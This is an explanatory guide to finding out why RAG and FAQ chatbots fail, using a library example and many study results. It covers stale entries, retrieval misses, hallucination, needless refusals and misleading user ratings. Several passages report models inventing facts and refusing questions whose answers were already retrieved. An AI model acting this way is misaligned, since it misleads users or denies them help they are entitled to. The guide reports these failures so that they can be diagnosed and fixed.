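Suppose the library now closes at 1 p.m. on Saturdays, but E3 still gives 5 p.m. Someone who asks about Saturday gets the right entry, but the closing time in it is out of date. Now suppose the library has switched from word-for-word replies to RAG, and E2 reads, "Renewing a card is free. Replacing a lost card costs £3." A user asks how to renew a card, and the model replies that renewal costs £3. E2 is correct, but the model has applied the replacement fee to renewals.

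Under the strict rule that an entry must be true of the user's case, the outdated E3 does not answer the Saturday question, so the answer is missing. But it is more practical to call E3 a faulty entry, because staff who treated the answer as missing might add a second entry on opening hours, leaving the database with two closing times.

### Reading the entry on its own

To tell the two failures apart, a staff member reads the retrieved entry without the chatbot's reply and checks whether the entry answers the question.

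| | The reply is good | The reply is bad |
|---|---|---|
| The entry alone would satisfy the question | Nothing to repair | Generation failure |
| The entry alone would not | The model made up for a faulty entry | Faulty entry |

Readers can spot an outdated entry only if they know the current facts. An entry that still gives the old time, 5 p.m., looks correct to anyone who hasn't heard about the new hours.

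The reader also needs the exact text the model received. Many RAG systems cut long documents into passages and retrieve only some of them, so someone who read the whole document could wrongly blame the model for missing information it never received. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about which platform a travel company introduced in April 2019. The document named an online booking platform, but the retrieved passage began one sentence too late, and the model replied that the platform was not specified.

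### How far faulty entries reach the user

A language model could in principle notice that an entry is wrong and correct it. In *RAGStress*, Yang, Ma and Du (2026) tested how often this happens. They took multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that covers 57 academic subjects, and had a language model turn each question into a short entry like those on an FAQ page. The same model then wrote faulty versions of every entry. Five models answered 700 of the questions under different conditions, with up to five retrieved entries each time. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

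| Model | No entries | Sound entries | Entries with a wrong answer | Sound and faulty entries mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6 | 99.7 | 74.7 | 95.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.7 | 99.4 | 52.2 | 82.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.1 | 99.9 | 50.4 | 91.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.1 | 100.0 | 29.9 | 81.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3 | 98.6 | 27.2 | 74.7 |

With wrong entries, all five models did worse than with no entries, and two did little better than guessing among four options. Knowing the subject was not enough to prevent this. Qwen3-32B beat Claude Opus 4.6 when neither had any entries, but it adopted the errors far more often. All five models scored at least 98.6% with correct entries, so a test using only those would not have revealed this difference.

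The library should expect worse results than those on MMLU. MMLU covers general knowledge, and its questions probably appeared in the models' training data, so the models often had a basis for rejecting a wrong entry. They have no such basis when the entry gives the wrong Saturday hours for a particular library.

In the mixed condition, the models recovered much of their accuracy even though about 79% of the retrieved entries were faulty. So having a correct entry beside an outdated one helps, but less than deleting the outdated one would.

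The test is less informative about vague entries. Yang and colleagues replaced the content of some entries with filler on the same topic, which lowered the models' accuracy by at most five percentage points on average. But Llama answered 94% of questions correctly with these entries and 42% with none, so the filler must still have revealed most of the answers. An entry that was vague about the point in question would probably lower accuracy more.

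Outdated text also causes errors when the current version is available. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave models web search and asked them about facts that change quickly. The two most accurate models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, failed mainly after retrieval, and mostly because other pages conflicted with the right one. Telling a model to trust the newest text does not fully solve the problem, because that text may apply to a different situation. An entry on Christmas opening hours may be more recent than E3 and still be wrong for an ordinary Saturday.

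Answer keys for test questions also go out of date. Hu and colleagues found that 86% of the errors in their answer keys arose because the facts or source pages had later changed. When the library corrects E3, it also has to correct the expected answer in its tests, or the chatbot's accurate new replies will count as failures.

### What a model does to a sound entry

Leung and colleagues built a RAG system and sorted its errors into 16 types, eight of which arise in generation. Many of their examples come from documents on finance, law and medicine. When asked what sentences two defendants had received, the model correctly gave four years for one, but for the other it replaced a five-year sentence with a right to appeal within 30 days. It invented a history of Parkinson's disease when asked for a patient's medical history. It also gave the punishment for a crime when asked for the facts, an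 irrelevant answer that a user could easily mistake for a search problem.

Small distortions matter most when readers need the exact wording. *Analyzing Quality-Latency-Resource Trade-offs in a Technical Documentation RAG Assistant Using LoRA Adaptation* (2026) examines an assistant for users of Kubernetes, a system for running software across many computers. Many of the assistant's remaining errors were slips in short commands, field names and version numbers. Unsupported additions were the second most common type of error. The library could avoid such slips in telephone numbers and fees by having the chatbot display the stored text word for word.

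Small models may hardly use the entry. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026), researchers gave models a passage that contained the answer and analysed 2,588 failures. In 61–100% of failures, depending on the model's size, the output had no meaningful overlap with the passage. The largest model, with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), refused to answer in 24% of its failures. Lowering the retrieval threshold would not prevent these needless refusals, because the model already had the text it needed.

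In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) looked for an explanation inside one model, Llama 3 8B. They traced how the words of the question and the retrieved text influenced the model's internal calculations, using 500 correct and 500 wrong answers from each of three question sets. For correct answers, influence passed through longer chains of steps and came from more of the text than for wrong answers, where a few words dominated. The comparison used ordinary search results, some of which may have lacked the evidence, so poor retrieval could explain part of the difference.

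A further experiment reduced that doubt by giving the model both supporting and distracting passages for each of 667 questions. The model answered 56.5% correctly. When it was wrong, it had processed the question less thoroughly and relied more on text that only superficially resembled the question. When the researchers made the question more influential and the retrieved text less influential in the model's early stages, accuracy rose to 61.6%. The gain of about 34 questions supports their explanation, but the model still answered about 256 questions incorrectly.

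The same effect could occur at the library with the question "How do I renew my card for borrowing books?" If the prompt contains both E1 and E2, the model may answer from E1 because that entry matches the words "borrowing" and "books". The chatbot would then still give the wrong answer, but the error would come from the model instead of the search.

### Barnett's seven failure points

*Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* (2024) contains an early list of RAG failures that several later studies build on. Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues drew the list from a tool for researchers, a tutor for students at Deakin University in Australia, and a test in which GPT-4 answered 1,000 biomedical questions. The list gives the kinds of failure but not how often each occurred.

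| Failure point | What happens | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Missing content | No document answers the question | Missing answer |
| Missed the top-ranked documents | The document with the answer ranks too low | Retrieval error |
| Not in context | The search finds the document, but the system leaves it out of the prompt | Later failure, before generation |
| Not extracted | The answer is in the prompt, but the model does not extract it | Generation failure |
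| Wrong format | The model ignores a request for a table or a list | Generation failure |
| Incorrect specificity | The reply is too general or too detailed for the user | Generation failure, unless the question was too vague |
| Incomplete | The reply omits information that was in the prompt | Generation failure |

The list has no separate category for faulty entries. Leung and colleagues extended it but also excluded faults in the documents. Staff using either version might record a reply that gives the outdated Saturday hours as a success, because it matches the entry.

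*RAGExplorer* (2026) presents software that checks for the seven points in order and assigns each wrong answer one main cause. For example, it checks whether the search found at least 70% of the marked evidence before checking for model errors. In one case study, two settings had nearly the same accuracy, but one missed fewer documents in the search and left more out of the prompt. This difference suggested adding a reranker, which the accuracy figures alone would not have suggested.

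### How general knowledge hides a missing answer

Barnett and colleagues warn that a system may reply to an on-topic question even when none of its documents contains the answer. If a chatbot returns stored text, the user can often spot the mismatch, for example when they ask about renewing an e-book and get instructions for printed books. A RAG chatbot might instead reply, "Yes, open the app and press Renew before the loan ends." This fits the question and may even be true, so neither the user nor a rater has reason to suspect that the chatbot has no entry on e-books.

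Models can often answer correctly without a stored entry. Without any entries, the five models in *RAGStress* answered 42–87% of the questions correctly, though guessing alone would have scored 25%. GPT-5.4 answered 48.6% of Hu and colleagues' questions correctly without searching the web. Suppose the library's model correctly answered 50 of the month's 200 questions that had no stored answer. Staff who assumed that every correct reply came from an entry would put coverage at 85% when it was 80%. They would also have no entry to update if the rules on e-books changed.

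A model can also answer "no" when the information is missing. Leung and colleagues asked how much a company had raised through large-scale financing in December 2018, which the documents did not cover. The model replied that the company had raised no funds. Similarly, if a library's documents don't mention parking, its chatbot could confidently tell a user that there is no car park.

The model's own knowledge interferes more on some subjects than on others. Leung and colleagues' automatic classifier attributed 46 of 1,222 errors on questions about Wikipedia articles mainly to the model's reliance on its own knowledge, compared with 4 of 832 errors on questions about the English documents on finance, law and medicine. These counts exclude cases where the model's own knowledge gave the right answer. To find those, staff have to check replies for statements that the retrieved text does not support,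 even if they are true.

### Counting failures at each stage

Several researchers have tried to measure how many failures arise at each stage. Muthyam (2026), in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, ran a small RAG system 56 times with different settings on the same 500 questions about Wikipedia passages. The system cut the passages into pieces, retrieved between two and five of them, and packed as many as would fit into the prompt. These are the averages for the 32 runs without deliberately corrupted search results:

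| Pieces retrieved | Right passage found | Answer in the prompt | Reply exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72.6% | 69.9% | 45.5% |
| 3 | 77.8% | 74.9% | 48.1% |
| 4 | 80.7% | 77.8% | 40.8% |
| 5 | 83.4% | 79.6% | 36.7% |

Retrieving five pieces instead of three found the right passage more often but produced worse replies. With five pieces, the search missed the right passage for 16.6% of questions, and packing the pieces into the prompt lost the answer for roughly another 4%. For at least 43% of questions, the answer was in the prompt but the reply was not exactly right. Muthyam reports a higher rate of packing failures because it also includes questions where the search had already failed.

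The 43% probably overstates how often the model misused good evidence. The scoring rejected correct replies that were worded differently, and the model, FLAN-T5-base, is small and old. It also accepted only 512 tokens (words or parts of words), and the question came after the retrieved text. If the system cut off the end of long prompts, the model may never have received the question, and these figures would include that packing failure as a generation failure. Such truncation could explain why exactly right replies fell from 49.6% to 19.6% when the system retrieved five pieces of up to 120 tokens instead of three, even though the answer was in the prompt more often.

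The original collection contained answers to all 500 questions, but the system lost some of them while preparing the text for search. When it cut passages into pieces of 80 tokens and discarded short leftovers, it lost the answers to 23 questions. With pieces of 140 tokens, it lost only 3.

Generation was also the most common cause of failure in a much larger system, which answers questions about Islam in Persian from about 735,000 documents. In *FARSIQA*, Asl and Minaei-Bidgoli (2025) analysed 122 poor replies from a test of 800 questions. A language model suggested a cause for each from the full record of the exchange, and people checked every label. They attributed 54.9% of the failures to generation and 27.9% to retrieval. The rest arose when the system split up the question, filtered the results or judged whether it had enough evidence. Typical generation failures included reasoning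 wrongly about complex relationships in the question and relying on a wrong document when a right one was also present.

Better ranking could not have fixed all of the 27.9%, because the main cause in that group was that the documents did not contain the information, which makes those cases missing answers. The system can search up to three times if it rates the evidence as insufficient, which should fix some retrieval failures and so raise the share of remaining failures caused by generation.

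### Why the shares do not carry over

Leung and colleagues show how much such shares depend on the test. They ran nearly the same system on three sets of questions, with small changes to how it split documents and how many passages it retrieved. An automatic classifier assigned each error to a stage:

| Test set | Splitting documents | Search | Reranking | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, law and medicine, in English | 29.7% | 31.5% | 7.1% | 32.7% |
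| Finance, law and medicine, in Chinese | 15.1% | 25.0% | 31.1% | 28.8% |
| Wikipedia articles | 0% | 21.7% | 2.0% | 76.4% |

Generation's share of the errors ranged from 29% to 76%, even though the language model was the same each time. The Wikipedia set came with passages that people had already prepared, so splitting caused no errors and the other stages accounted for larger shares.

A failure type's share of errors can also rise when a system improves. After the researchers changed how the system split the English documents and gave the model more passages, total errors fell from 832 to 534. Generation failures barely changed, going from 272 to 288, but their share of errors rose from 32.7% to 53.9%. A developer who looked only at this share might think the model had become much worse. As a percentage of all 3,108 questions, generation failures rose only from 8.8% to 9.3%.

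The shares depend on who assigns the causes, even for the same errors. People checked 377 of the English errors and agreed with the classifier about which stage caused the error in only 57.8% of cases. They attributed 43% of these errors to search and 25% to generation, while the classifier attributed 34% to search and 32% to generation. If the library relied on such a classifier, it might replace its language model when the larger problem was its search.

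## What user ratings and follow-up behaviour reveal

A thumbs-down records that a user was dissatisfied, but not why. At the library, a user might press it after a retrieval error (the question about renewing a card), a false match (the question about e-books) or a needless refusal (the question about an expired card). The user who asked about football might also press it, although the chatbot was right to decline. Someone correctly told that the library is closed all weekend may press it because the news is unwelcome.

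Users also reject correct answers because they doubt the chatbot. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who thought a question was difficult for a chatbot were much more likely to disagree with its correct answer. The study measured agreement, not ratings, but someone who doesn't believe an answer is unlikely to give it a thumbs-up.

### Why a thumbs-up can mislead

People usually ask a question because they do not know the answer, so they may not recognise a wrong one. In *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses* (2024), Łajewska, Balog and colleagues tested this with 96 crowdworkers. They wrote correct and incorrect answers to ten questions, with and without a source. For a question about where to combine hiking with wineries famous for Malbec, the correct answer recommended Mendoza in Argentina, and the incorrect one recommended Penedès in Spain, which does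 not produce Malbec. Each worker saw only one version of each answer.

The errors had no significant effect on satisfaction (p = 0.306), and neither did leaving out the source. Workers rated the factual correctness of true and false answers slightly differently (p = 0.014), but the difference was below the researchers' threshold for a "small" effect. Workers who said they knew the subject were no better at spotting the errors. In a second experiment, 27 workers noticed when answers to contested questions covered only one side, and this affected their satisfaction.

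Łajewska and colleagues made the errors easy to detect, so users may miss even more errors in real replies. On the other hand, the workers had not asked the questions themselves and did not have to act on the answers. A library user who is told the library closes at 5 p.m. and finds the door locked at 3 p.m. will discover the error, but may already have given the reply a thumbs-up.

Trust in an organisation can make errors harder to notice. In *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024), the UK's Government Digital Service says some users believed the chatbot's answers could not be wrong because they came from GOV.UK. Others thought they would spot any errors, or that an answer would be wrong only if they had asked the question badly.

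GOV.UK Chat needed expert checks as well as user surveys. *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reports that nearly 70% of 157 survey respondents found its answers useful and just under 65% were satisfied. But *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024) reports that the answers in this test were not accurate enough for a site like GOV.UK.

Accuracy scores later rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%, according to *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat*. Satisfaction in a later survey was 64%, almost the same as before. But that survey had only 45 responses and a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so satisfaction may have risen or fallen. Satisfaction also depends on speed. The chatbot took 10.7 seconds on average to answer, and people in another test were more satisfied when the team simulated faster replies.

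### Ratings for the month of 1,000 questions

Ratings also misrepresent how often a chatbot fails, because some users are more likely to rate than others. Suppose that 5% of the library's users who get a right answer give it a thumbs-up, while 20% of those who get an irrelevant answer and 10% of those who get a fallback reply give a thumbs-down. Nobody else rates. Both these rates and the month of questions they apply to are invented.

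| Outcome | Questions | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 640 | 32 | 0 |
| Retrieval error | 100 | 0 | 20 |
| False match | 130 | 0 | 26 |
| Needless refusal | 60 | 0 | 6 |
| Correct refusal | 70 | 0 | 7 |
| Total | 1,000 | 32 | 59 |

Of the 91 ratings, 65% are negative, although only 36% of users left without a right answer. The chatbot's own error rate is lower, at 29%, because 70 of the users who left without a right answer had asked questions it was right to decline. Fallback replies account for 36% of the unanswered questions but only 22% of the thumbs-downs, so staff who relied on the ratings would underestimate how often the chatbot declines to answer.

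A change in which users leave ratings can look like a change in the chatbot's quality. If the library added a message encouraging satisfied users to rate, and 20% of those with right answers did so, there would be 128 thumbs-ups. The negative share would fall from 65% to 32%, even though the chatbot's replies had not changed. If 2% of the users with right answers gave a thumbs-down because they disliked what they read, there would be about 13 more negative ratings, and almost one in five thumbs-downs would be for a right answer.

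The second library has the same totals but very few missing answers. At the same rates, its users would also give 32 thumbs-ups and 59 thumbs-downs, so the ratings would not distinguish the two libraries. But 54 of the second library's thumbs-downs would come from retrieval errors and needless refusals, compared with 26 at the first.

Negative ratings are still a good place to look for failures. In the first library, 52 of the 59 thumbs-downs (88%) marked a chatbot mistake, whereas a random sample of 59 conversations would contain about 17 mistakes. A random sample is better for estimating how common each failure is, because it also includes conversations that users did not rate.

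### Who answers when asked

Real feedback rates vary, and FAQ Finder's was about 20%. *Understanding the User Experience of Customer Service Chatbots* (Kvale, Freddi and colleagues, 2020) analysed 5,687 survey responses from users of the Norwegian customer-service chatbot run by Telenor, a telecommunications company. Of the users invited, 18% responded, but their responses covered only about 4% of all conversations because Telenor invited only logged-in customers who had not answered a similar survey in the previous three months.

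Customers' satisfaction closely followed whether they thought their problem had been solved. Of those who said it was fully solved, 97% were satisfied, compared with 55% of those who said it was partly solved and 4% of those who said it was unsolved. But the same people judged both, so a customer who believed a wrong answer could have reported a solved problem and high satisfaction.

Satisfaction also varied with the subject of the question and tended to be higher where the chatbot gave concrete, detailed help, for example by using information from the customer's account. Poor ratings for answers about bills may therefore mean that customers want to see their own bills, which better retrieval from an FAQ database could not provide.

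Ratings of Ai2 Scholar QA, a RAG system that writes reports from scientific papers, were much more positive than those in the library example. Singh, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Ai2 Scholar QA*, report that 8,219 visitors asked 30,200 questions in nine weeks and gave 2,433 thumbs ratings, or about eight for every 100 questions. Of these ratings, 85% were positive. If satisfied users were about four times as likely to leave a rating as dissatisfied ones, 85% of ratings could be positive with only 60% of users satisfied. The researchers do not report how users who left no rating felt.

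### What written comments add

Singh and colleagues also read 383 neutral or negative comments and sorted them into five groups. From most to least common, these were requests for more detail, incorrect or missing references, off-topic answers or misunderstood questions, general remarks about quality, and problems with language or format. They give no counts for the groups.

Some comments reveal much more about the cause of a failure than a thumbs-down does. One user said the cited paper was about dietary cholesterol in rabbits, not rats. If that is right, the system found a source but misreported it, which is a generation failure. Another complained that a report covered only one model when others existed. That could be a retrieval error, a gap in the collection or an omission by the language model. Singh and colleagues suggest that better retrieval might help with off-topic answers and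 faulty references, but they do not trace each complaint to its cause.

Li, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Using Interactive Feedback to Improve the Accuracy and Explainability of Question Answering*, collected explanations more systematically. They built a retrieval system from the Covid-19 pages of public health agencies and showed crowdworkers its top two answers to each question. The workers rated each answer on a four-level scale, from "excellent" to "bad", and explained why. Their collection, FeedbackQA, contains about 9,400 ratings with explanations.

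The researchers examined 100 of the explanations. Most included a general verdict, and many also identified useful, irrelevant or missing content. One worker wrote that an answer described the risks of going online but not how to protect against them. A rating alone would have shown only that the answer needed improvement.

A user's comment can show what a reply lacks, but not whether another entry contains it. In FeedbackQA, another passage usually contained the missing information because people had written the questions to fit particular passages, so a wrong answer was normally a retrieval error. A library user could write the same comment when no entry contains the answer.

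Li, Sharma and colleagues then used the feedback to train a reranker that rescored the system's top five answers. The table shows how often the right answer came first for the system that collected the feedback and for a stronger one.

| Reranker's training data | Original system | Stronger system |
|---|---|---|
| No reranker | 64.75% | 67.42% |
| Original questions and answers | 65.98% | 68.33% |
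| User feedback | 66.59% | 69.12% |
| Both | 67.97% | 70.10% |

Feedback helped more than the original training data, although there was less feedback. The gain was under two percentage points and varied by source. Accuracy on the original system rose from 47% to 55% for Australian pages but fell from 81% to 77% for World Health Organization pages. The reranker in this test learned to predict the ratings. A version that also learned to write explanations did slightly worse, so the improvement did not depend on the written comments.

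The explanations helped people judge answers. New workers who rated 60 answers matched the original label 69% of the time without an explanation and 88% of the time with a human-written one. The correlation between workers' ratings rose from 0.31 to 0.80. Part of this gain is probably circular, because an explanation that begins "This does not answer the question" reveals the original worker's rating. Still, a comment could help library staff notice a mismatch they would otherwise miss.

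### Forms that ask for a reason

Many users will not write a comment, so a chatbot can ask those who press thumbs-down to choose a reason from a short list.

| What the user chooses | Possible causes | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-down only | Any failure, a correct refusal or dislike of a right answer | It does not separate these |
| "Off the subject" | Retrieval error, false match, or a language model that answered a different question | The user may have typed something other than what they meant |
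| "Incomplete" | A gap in the database, a vague entry, the wrong choice of entry, or a detail the language model left out | The user may want more detail than the library intends to provide |
| "Out of date" | A faulty entry, or an old entry ranked above a current one | Only users who know the current facts can choose it correctly |

Staff can follow up "out of date" reports most easily, because they can compare the entry with the current facts. But the experiment by Łajewska and colleagues suggests that users will miss many factual errors, so entries may be out of date even if nobody reports them. Users should find it easier to judge whether an answer is incomplete.

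The reason "off the subject" distinguishes irrelevant answers from other complaints but does not show what caused them. If all 46 library users who gave an irrelevant answer a thumbs-down chose it, the group would still contain both 20 retrieval errors and 26 false matches. The e-book user might choose "incomplete" instead, because the instructions for printed books are on a related subject.

The form does not need an option for "The chatbot didn't answer", since the log already records fallback replies. Asking what the user hoped to find would be more useful after a fallback.

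### Rephrasing and correcting

Most users do not rate a reply, but their next message may show what they thought of it. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled 109 conversations with general-purpose chatbots for this kind of feedback. Some users rephrased their request, some pointed out an error with or without correcting it, and some asked for missing information. Praise was rare, and it was an unreliable sign of quality because some users praised a chatbot for complying with a harmful request.

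People agreed fairly well on which messages contained feedback (kappa was 0.70), but the language model GPT-4o-mini was much less reliable. Only 61% of the messages it labelled as feedback matched the human labels, and it found only 36% of the messages that people had labelled as feedback. Newer models may do better, but a library that uses one to search its log should test it on conversations that staff have labelled.

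A correction such as "no, my library card" shows that the user wanted E2. E2 was in the database, so the first reply was a retrieval error.

Rephrasing alone is weaker evidence. It suggests that the user still wants an answer and thinks the chatbot may have one, but users cannot see the database. The reply to the new wording is more informative. For example, "My card has run out, what now?" might get a fallback reply, and "How do I renew my library card?" might then get entry E2. If both messages ask for the same thing and nobody added E2 in between, the first reply was a needless refusal. If the second wording fails too, the answer may be missing or the search may have failed twice.

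*A Conversation Analysis of Non-Progress and Coping Strategies* (Li, Yeh and colleagues, 2020) examined what people do when a chatbot fails to help. It analysed 17,136 exchanges between 1,685 users and a Taiwanese bank's chatbot over three months in 2017. The conversation stalled in 9.4% of exchanges. It stalled after 25% of typed messages, but after only 0.4% of clicks on buttons or suggested replies.

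The researchers sorted the stalls into 12 types by combining two kinds of chatbot error with six kinds of user message. The chatbot misread the message and replied to something else in about 47% of stalls, and gave a fallback reply in the other 53%. Most messages (88%) were of a kind the chatbot expected but used words it did not recognise correctly. The other five kinds were extra explanations of an earlier message, unfinished messages, attempts to finish them, attempts to stay on an earlier topic and attempts to start again.

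Users then did the following:

| What users did after a stall | Share |
|---|---|
| Reworded or repeated the message, or asked something else on the same subject | 35% |
| Dropped the subject for a while | 27% |
| Stopped using the chatbot for more than 10 days | 18% |
| Switched to another subject and did not return to the first for more than 10 days | 13% |
| Left the conversation and returned within 10 days | 7% |

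Staff who looked only for rephrased questions would miss about two-thirds of the stalls. For messages of the expected kind, users reacted to a wrong reply much as they did to a fallback. The researchers excluded messages outside the bank's services but do not report how many of the remaining requests had a stored answer, so the figures cannot show whether people rephrase more often when an answer exists.

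Sometimes a message that looks like a rephrased question is only the rest of the previous message. A library user might send "How do I renew" and then "my library card" as two messages. If the chatbot answers the first immediately, the log will contain a poor reply followed by what looks like a correction. Writing a new entry would not solve this problem, but Li, Yeh and colleagues recommend a short delay before replying, or processing several messages together.

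### Leaving

Users may stop sending messages because they have given up or because they have found what they needed. Someone who asks for the Saturday closing time and gets it has no reason to write again. Thuma's HIV/AIDS system shows that silence can be counted as either success or failure. In the main design, the system sent a question with its answer and treated a user who did not reply within a set time as satisfied.

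Thuma changed the procedure to measure when people gave up. The system first sent only the stored question, and the user had to reply "YES" to get the answer or "NO" to see the next question. A "YES" counted as good abandonment, meaning the user stopped because the search succeeded. An hour's silence, a new question or a rephrased one counted as bad abandonment.

Twenty people in Glasgow tried this version with 16 questions from the Botswana study. The system ranked the right entry in the top three for eight questions and between fourth and seventh for five. It found no right entry for the other three. Half of the participants received the easier set first and half the harder set.

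People who started with the easier questions tended to give up sooner. Thuma suggests that they had become used to quick answers and lost patience when the later questions took longer. If so, improving a library's search could lead users to abandon the remaining difficult questions earlier. How long people stay depends partly on their earlier experience, so it is a poor measure of how bad a particular reply was.

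Even the explicit replies were sometimes misleading. Some participants answered "YES" to a question they knew was irrelevant because they were curious about its answer, and some answered "NO" to a relevant one. Thuma also gave the participants their questions, so they may have been more or less patient than people with a real worry about HIV.

In the bank's log, users often left without complaining first. About 45% of those who stopped using the chatbot for more than 10 days did so after a single stall, so an alert triggered only by several failures in a row would come too late for them. The risk of leaving rose from 15% after the first stall to 26% after a second in a row. Before leaving, users were more likely to have reworded their message than switched subject. A conversation that ends soon after a reworded question is therefore worth checking, although the rewording may have worked.

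A user who abandons a question gives little indication of why the chatbot failed. A bank customer who gets no help can turn to the website, a branch or the telephone, whether the database lacked the answer or the search missed it. In Thuma's main design, a human manager checks whether the database has an answer to each abandoned question.

### Asking for a person

A request to talk to staff is easier to detect than silence, but it can have several causes. After an irrelevant answer or a fallback reply, it suggests the chatbot has failed and the user still needs help. At the start of a conversation, it may only mean that the user prefers talking to a person. The number of requests also depends on the chatbot's design, since a fallback reply that offers to contact staff will prompt more people to ask.

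Some users need a human adviser because their question depends on private information. In the GOV.UK Chat pilots, some users wanted an adviser who could see their personal details, which the chatbot could not see. Users can ask for a person even after the chatbot has retrieved the correct entry, for example when a library user has read the general rules on fines and wants to know what they owe.

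## Finding the cause of a failed question from the log

Ratings and follow-up messages help staff find failed questions, but rarely show what the database contained or how the search ranked its contents. To find the cause, someone has to retrace what the chatbot did, using the log and the database as it was on the day of the question.

### Six questions, in order

| Question | What settles it | If there is a problem |
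|---|---|---|
| 1. Can a person understand the message in context? | The message as typed, the messages before it, and the text the chatbot searched with | Unclear question, or the chatbot lost the context |
| 2. Did any entry answer it that day? | A person's search of the saved database version | Missing answer: a false match if the chatbot returned an entry, a correct refusal if it declined |
| 3. Was that entry among the candidates, and at what rank? | The logged candidates and their scores | Retrieval error, if the chatbot returned another entry |
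| 4. Did the threshold block it? | The threshold in force and the entry's score | Needless refusal |
| 5. Was the entry sound? | A member of staff who knows the current facts | Faulty entry |
| 6. Did the reply follow the entry? | The reply as it appeared on screen, next to the retrieved text | Generation failure |

An outdated entry still counts as an answer at question 2, because question 5 deals with it.

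Suppose the library uses RAG, and someone who has just asked about renewing a library card writes, "How much is it?" The chatbot replies, "£3." From the earlier message, "it" clearly means renewing the card, and the logged search was "cost of renewing library card". E2 was in the database that day, ranked first in the results and scored 0.81, above the threshold of 0.60. It reads, "Renewing a card is free. Replacing a lost card costs £3," and the front desk confirms both facts. The reply contradicts the entry, so this is a generation failure. If the chatbot had searched for "How much is it?" and E2 had not been among the candidates, the cause would have been the lost context.

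The diagnostic system that Jiang and colleagues built for the Argonne supercomputing chatbot works in a similar way. It applies 28 rules in a fixed order and stops at the first that fits. The first rules check for outages and broken tools, which the library should also rule out before question 1. The order matters because a reply based on the wrong text is usually also incomplete and incorrect. If the system checked the reply first, it would attribute search errors to the language model. For the same reason, the part of the system that evaluates the search never receives the reply.

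A refusal can pass the first five questions and fail only the last. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) compared commercial RAG products, including one from their own company, CustomGPT.ai. For each failure, they checked whether the retrieved text contained the answer and whether the grading was at fault. In pilot runs, their product had retrieved the answer but refused to give it in a third of its failures.

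Some failures will remain unexplained, often because the log lacks a field. Jiang and colleagues label these "unknown" and use "no failure" only when evidence shows that the search and the reply were both good. An early version of their system left 900 of 2,174 exchanges unexplained, most of which had no verdict on whether the retrieved text was sufficient. Once the system could supply that verdict more often, the number fell to 309.

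### Why someone must search the database separately

Question 2 takes the most work because staff can't answer it from the log. The log lists only the entries that the chatbot's search found, so an entry is absent whether the search missed it or nobody wrote it. Staff who relied on the log would count some retrieval errors as missing answers.

The chatbot returned a correct entry for 640 of the library's 1,000 questions that month. Staff who assumed it found every available answer would estimate coverage at 64%, when it was 80%. They could correct part of this error by checking the lower-ranked candidates in the log, but they would still miss correct entries that were not among the candidates.

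*MAM-AI* (2026) describes an assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar and compares seven search methods on 3,185 clinical questions. The assistant's own method put a passage with a complete, specific answer in its top three for 70.4% of the questions, while the best method did so for 75.3%. So for at least 4.9% of the questions, or about one in six of those the assistant's method missed, the collection contained such a passage but the search left it out of the top three. The real share is probably higher, since both methods could miss the same passage.

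Whoever checks the library's database should therefore start from the user's question, without seeing the chatbot's reply or candidates. In a large database, they should try several wordings, search with both word matching and embeddings, browse the relevant topic, and ask whoever writes the entries on that subject. They must search the version of the database from the day the question was asked.

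Software can do some of this diagnosis, but it makes mistakes. In an early trial on 97 exchanges, Jiang and colleagues' system wrongly identified missing documentation as the cause ten times. With better evidence, it did so four times. In a later comparison, the fixed rules produced this error five times, while a language model that could search and read the documentation produced it once.

Automatic searches can also give different results each time. Between two runs, the system reworded all 78 test questions differently, which changed the final diagnosis for 16% of exchanges. The researchers now save the rewordings so they can repeat a diagnosis exactly. A library's staff could likewise note which searches they tried before declaring an answer missing.

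The library could also test its staff's checking by mixing in questions known to have no answer in the database, along with some whose answers are there but hard to find. Similarly, Do Rosario and colleagues included 18 questions that they had verified the documents could not answer, to see whether the products would decline them.

### A sample from the month of 1,000 questions

Searching the database for all 1,000 questions would take a long time, so the staff check a random sample. The chatbot answered 870 questions and declined 130. They check one in five of the answered questions (174) and one in two of the declined ones (65), because one in five of the declined ones would be only 26. If the sample exactly matches the month, they find the following:

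| Finding | Number in sample | Multiply by | Estimate for the month | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 128 | 5 | 640 | ±57 |
| Retrieval error | 20 | 5 | 100 | ±41 |
| False match | 26 | 5 | 130 | ±46 |
| Needless refusal | 30 | 2 | 60 | ±16 |
| Correct refusal | 35 | 2 | 70 | ±16 |

The multiplication corrects for the staff having checked a larger share of the refusals. For that reason alone, the sample contains more needless refusals than retrieval errors. Over the whole month, retrieval errors were more common.

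A real sample would differ somewhat from these counts by chance. The margin for a group of *N* questions, of which the staff check *n* and find a share *p* with a particular cause, is approximately

1.96 × *N* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For retrieval errors, *p* is 20/174 = 0.115, so the margin is 1.96 × 870 × √(0.115 × 0.885 / 174) = 41, and the true number is probably between 59 and 141. This formula is meant for samples from a very large group. The staff checked a fifth of the 870 questions, and adjusting for that (the finite-population correction) narrows the margin to about 37. Neither margin accounts for mistakes by the checkers.

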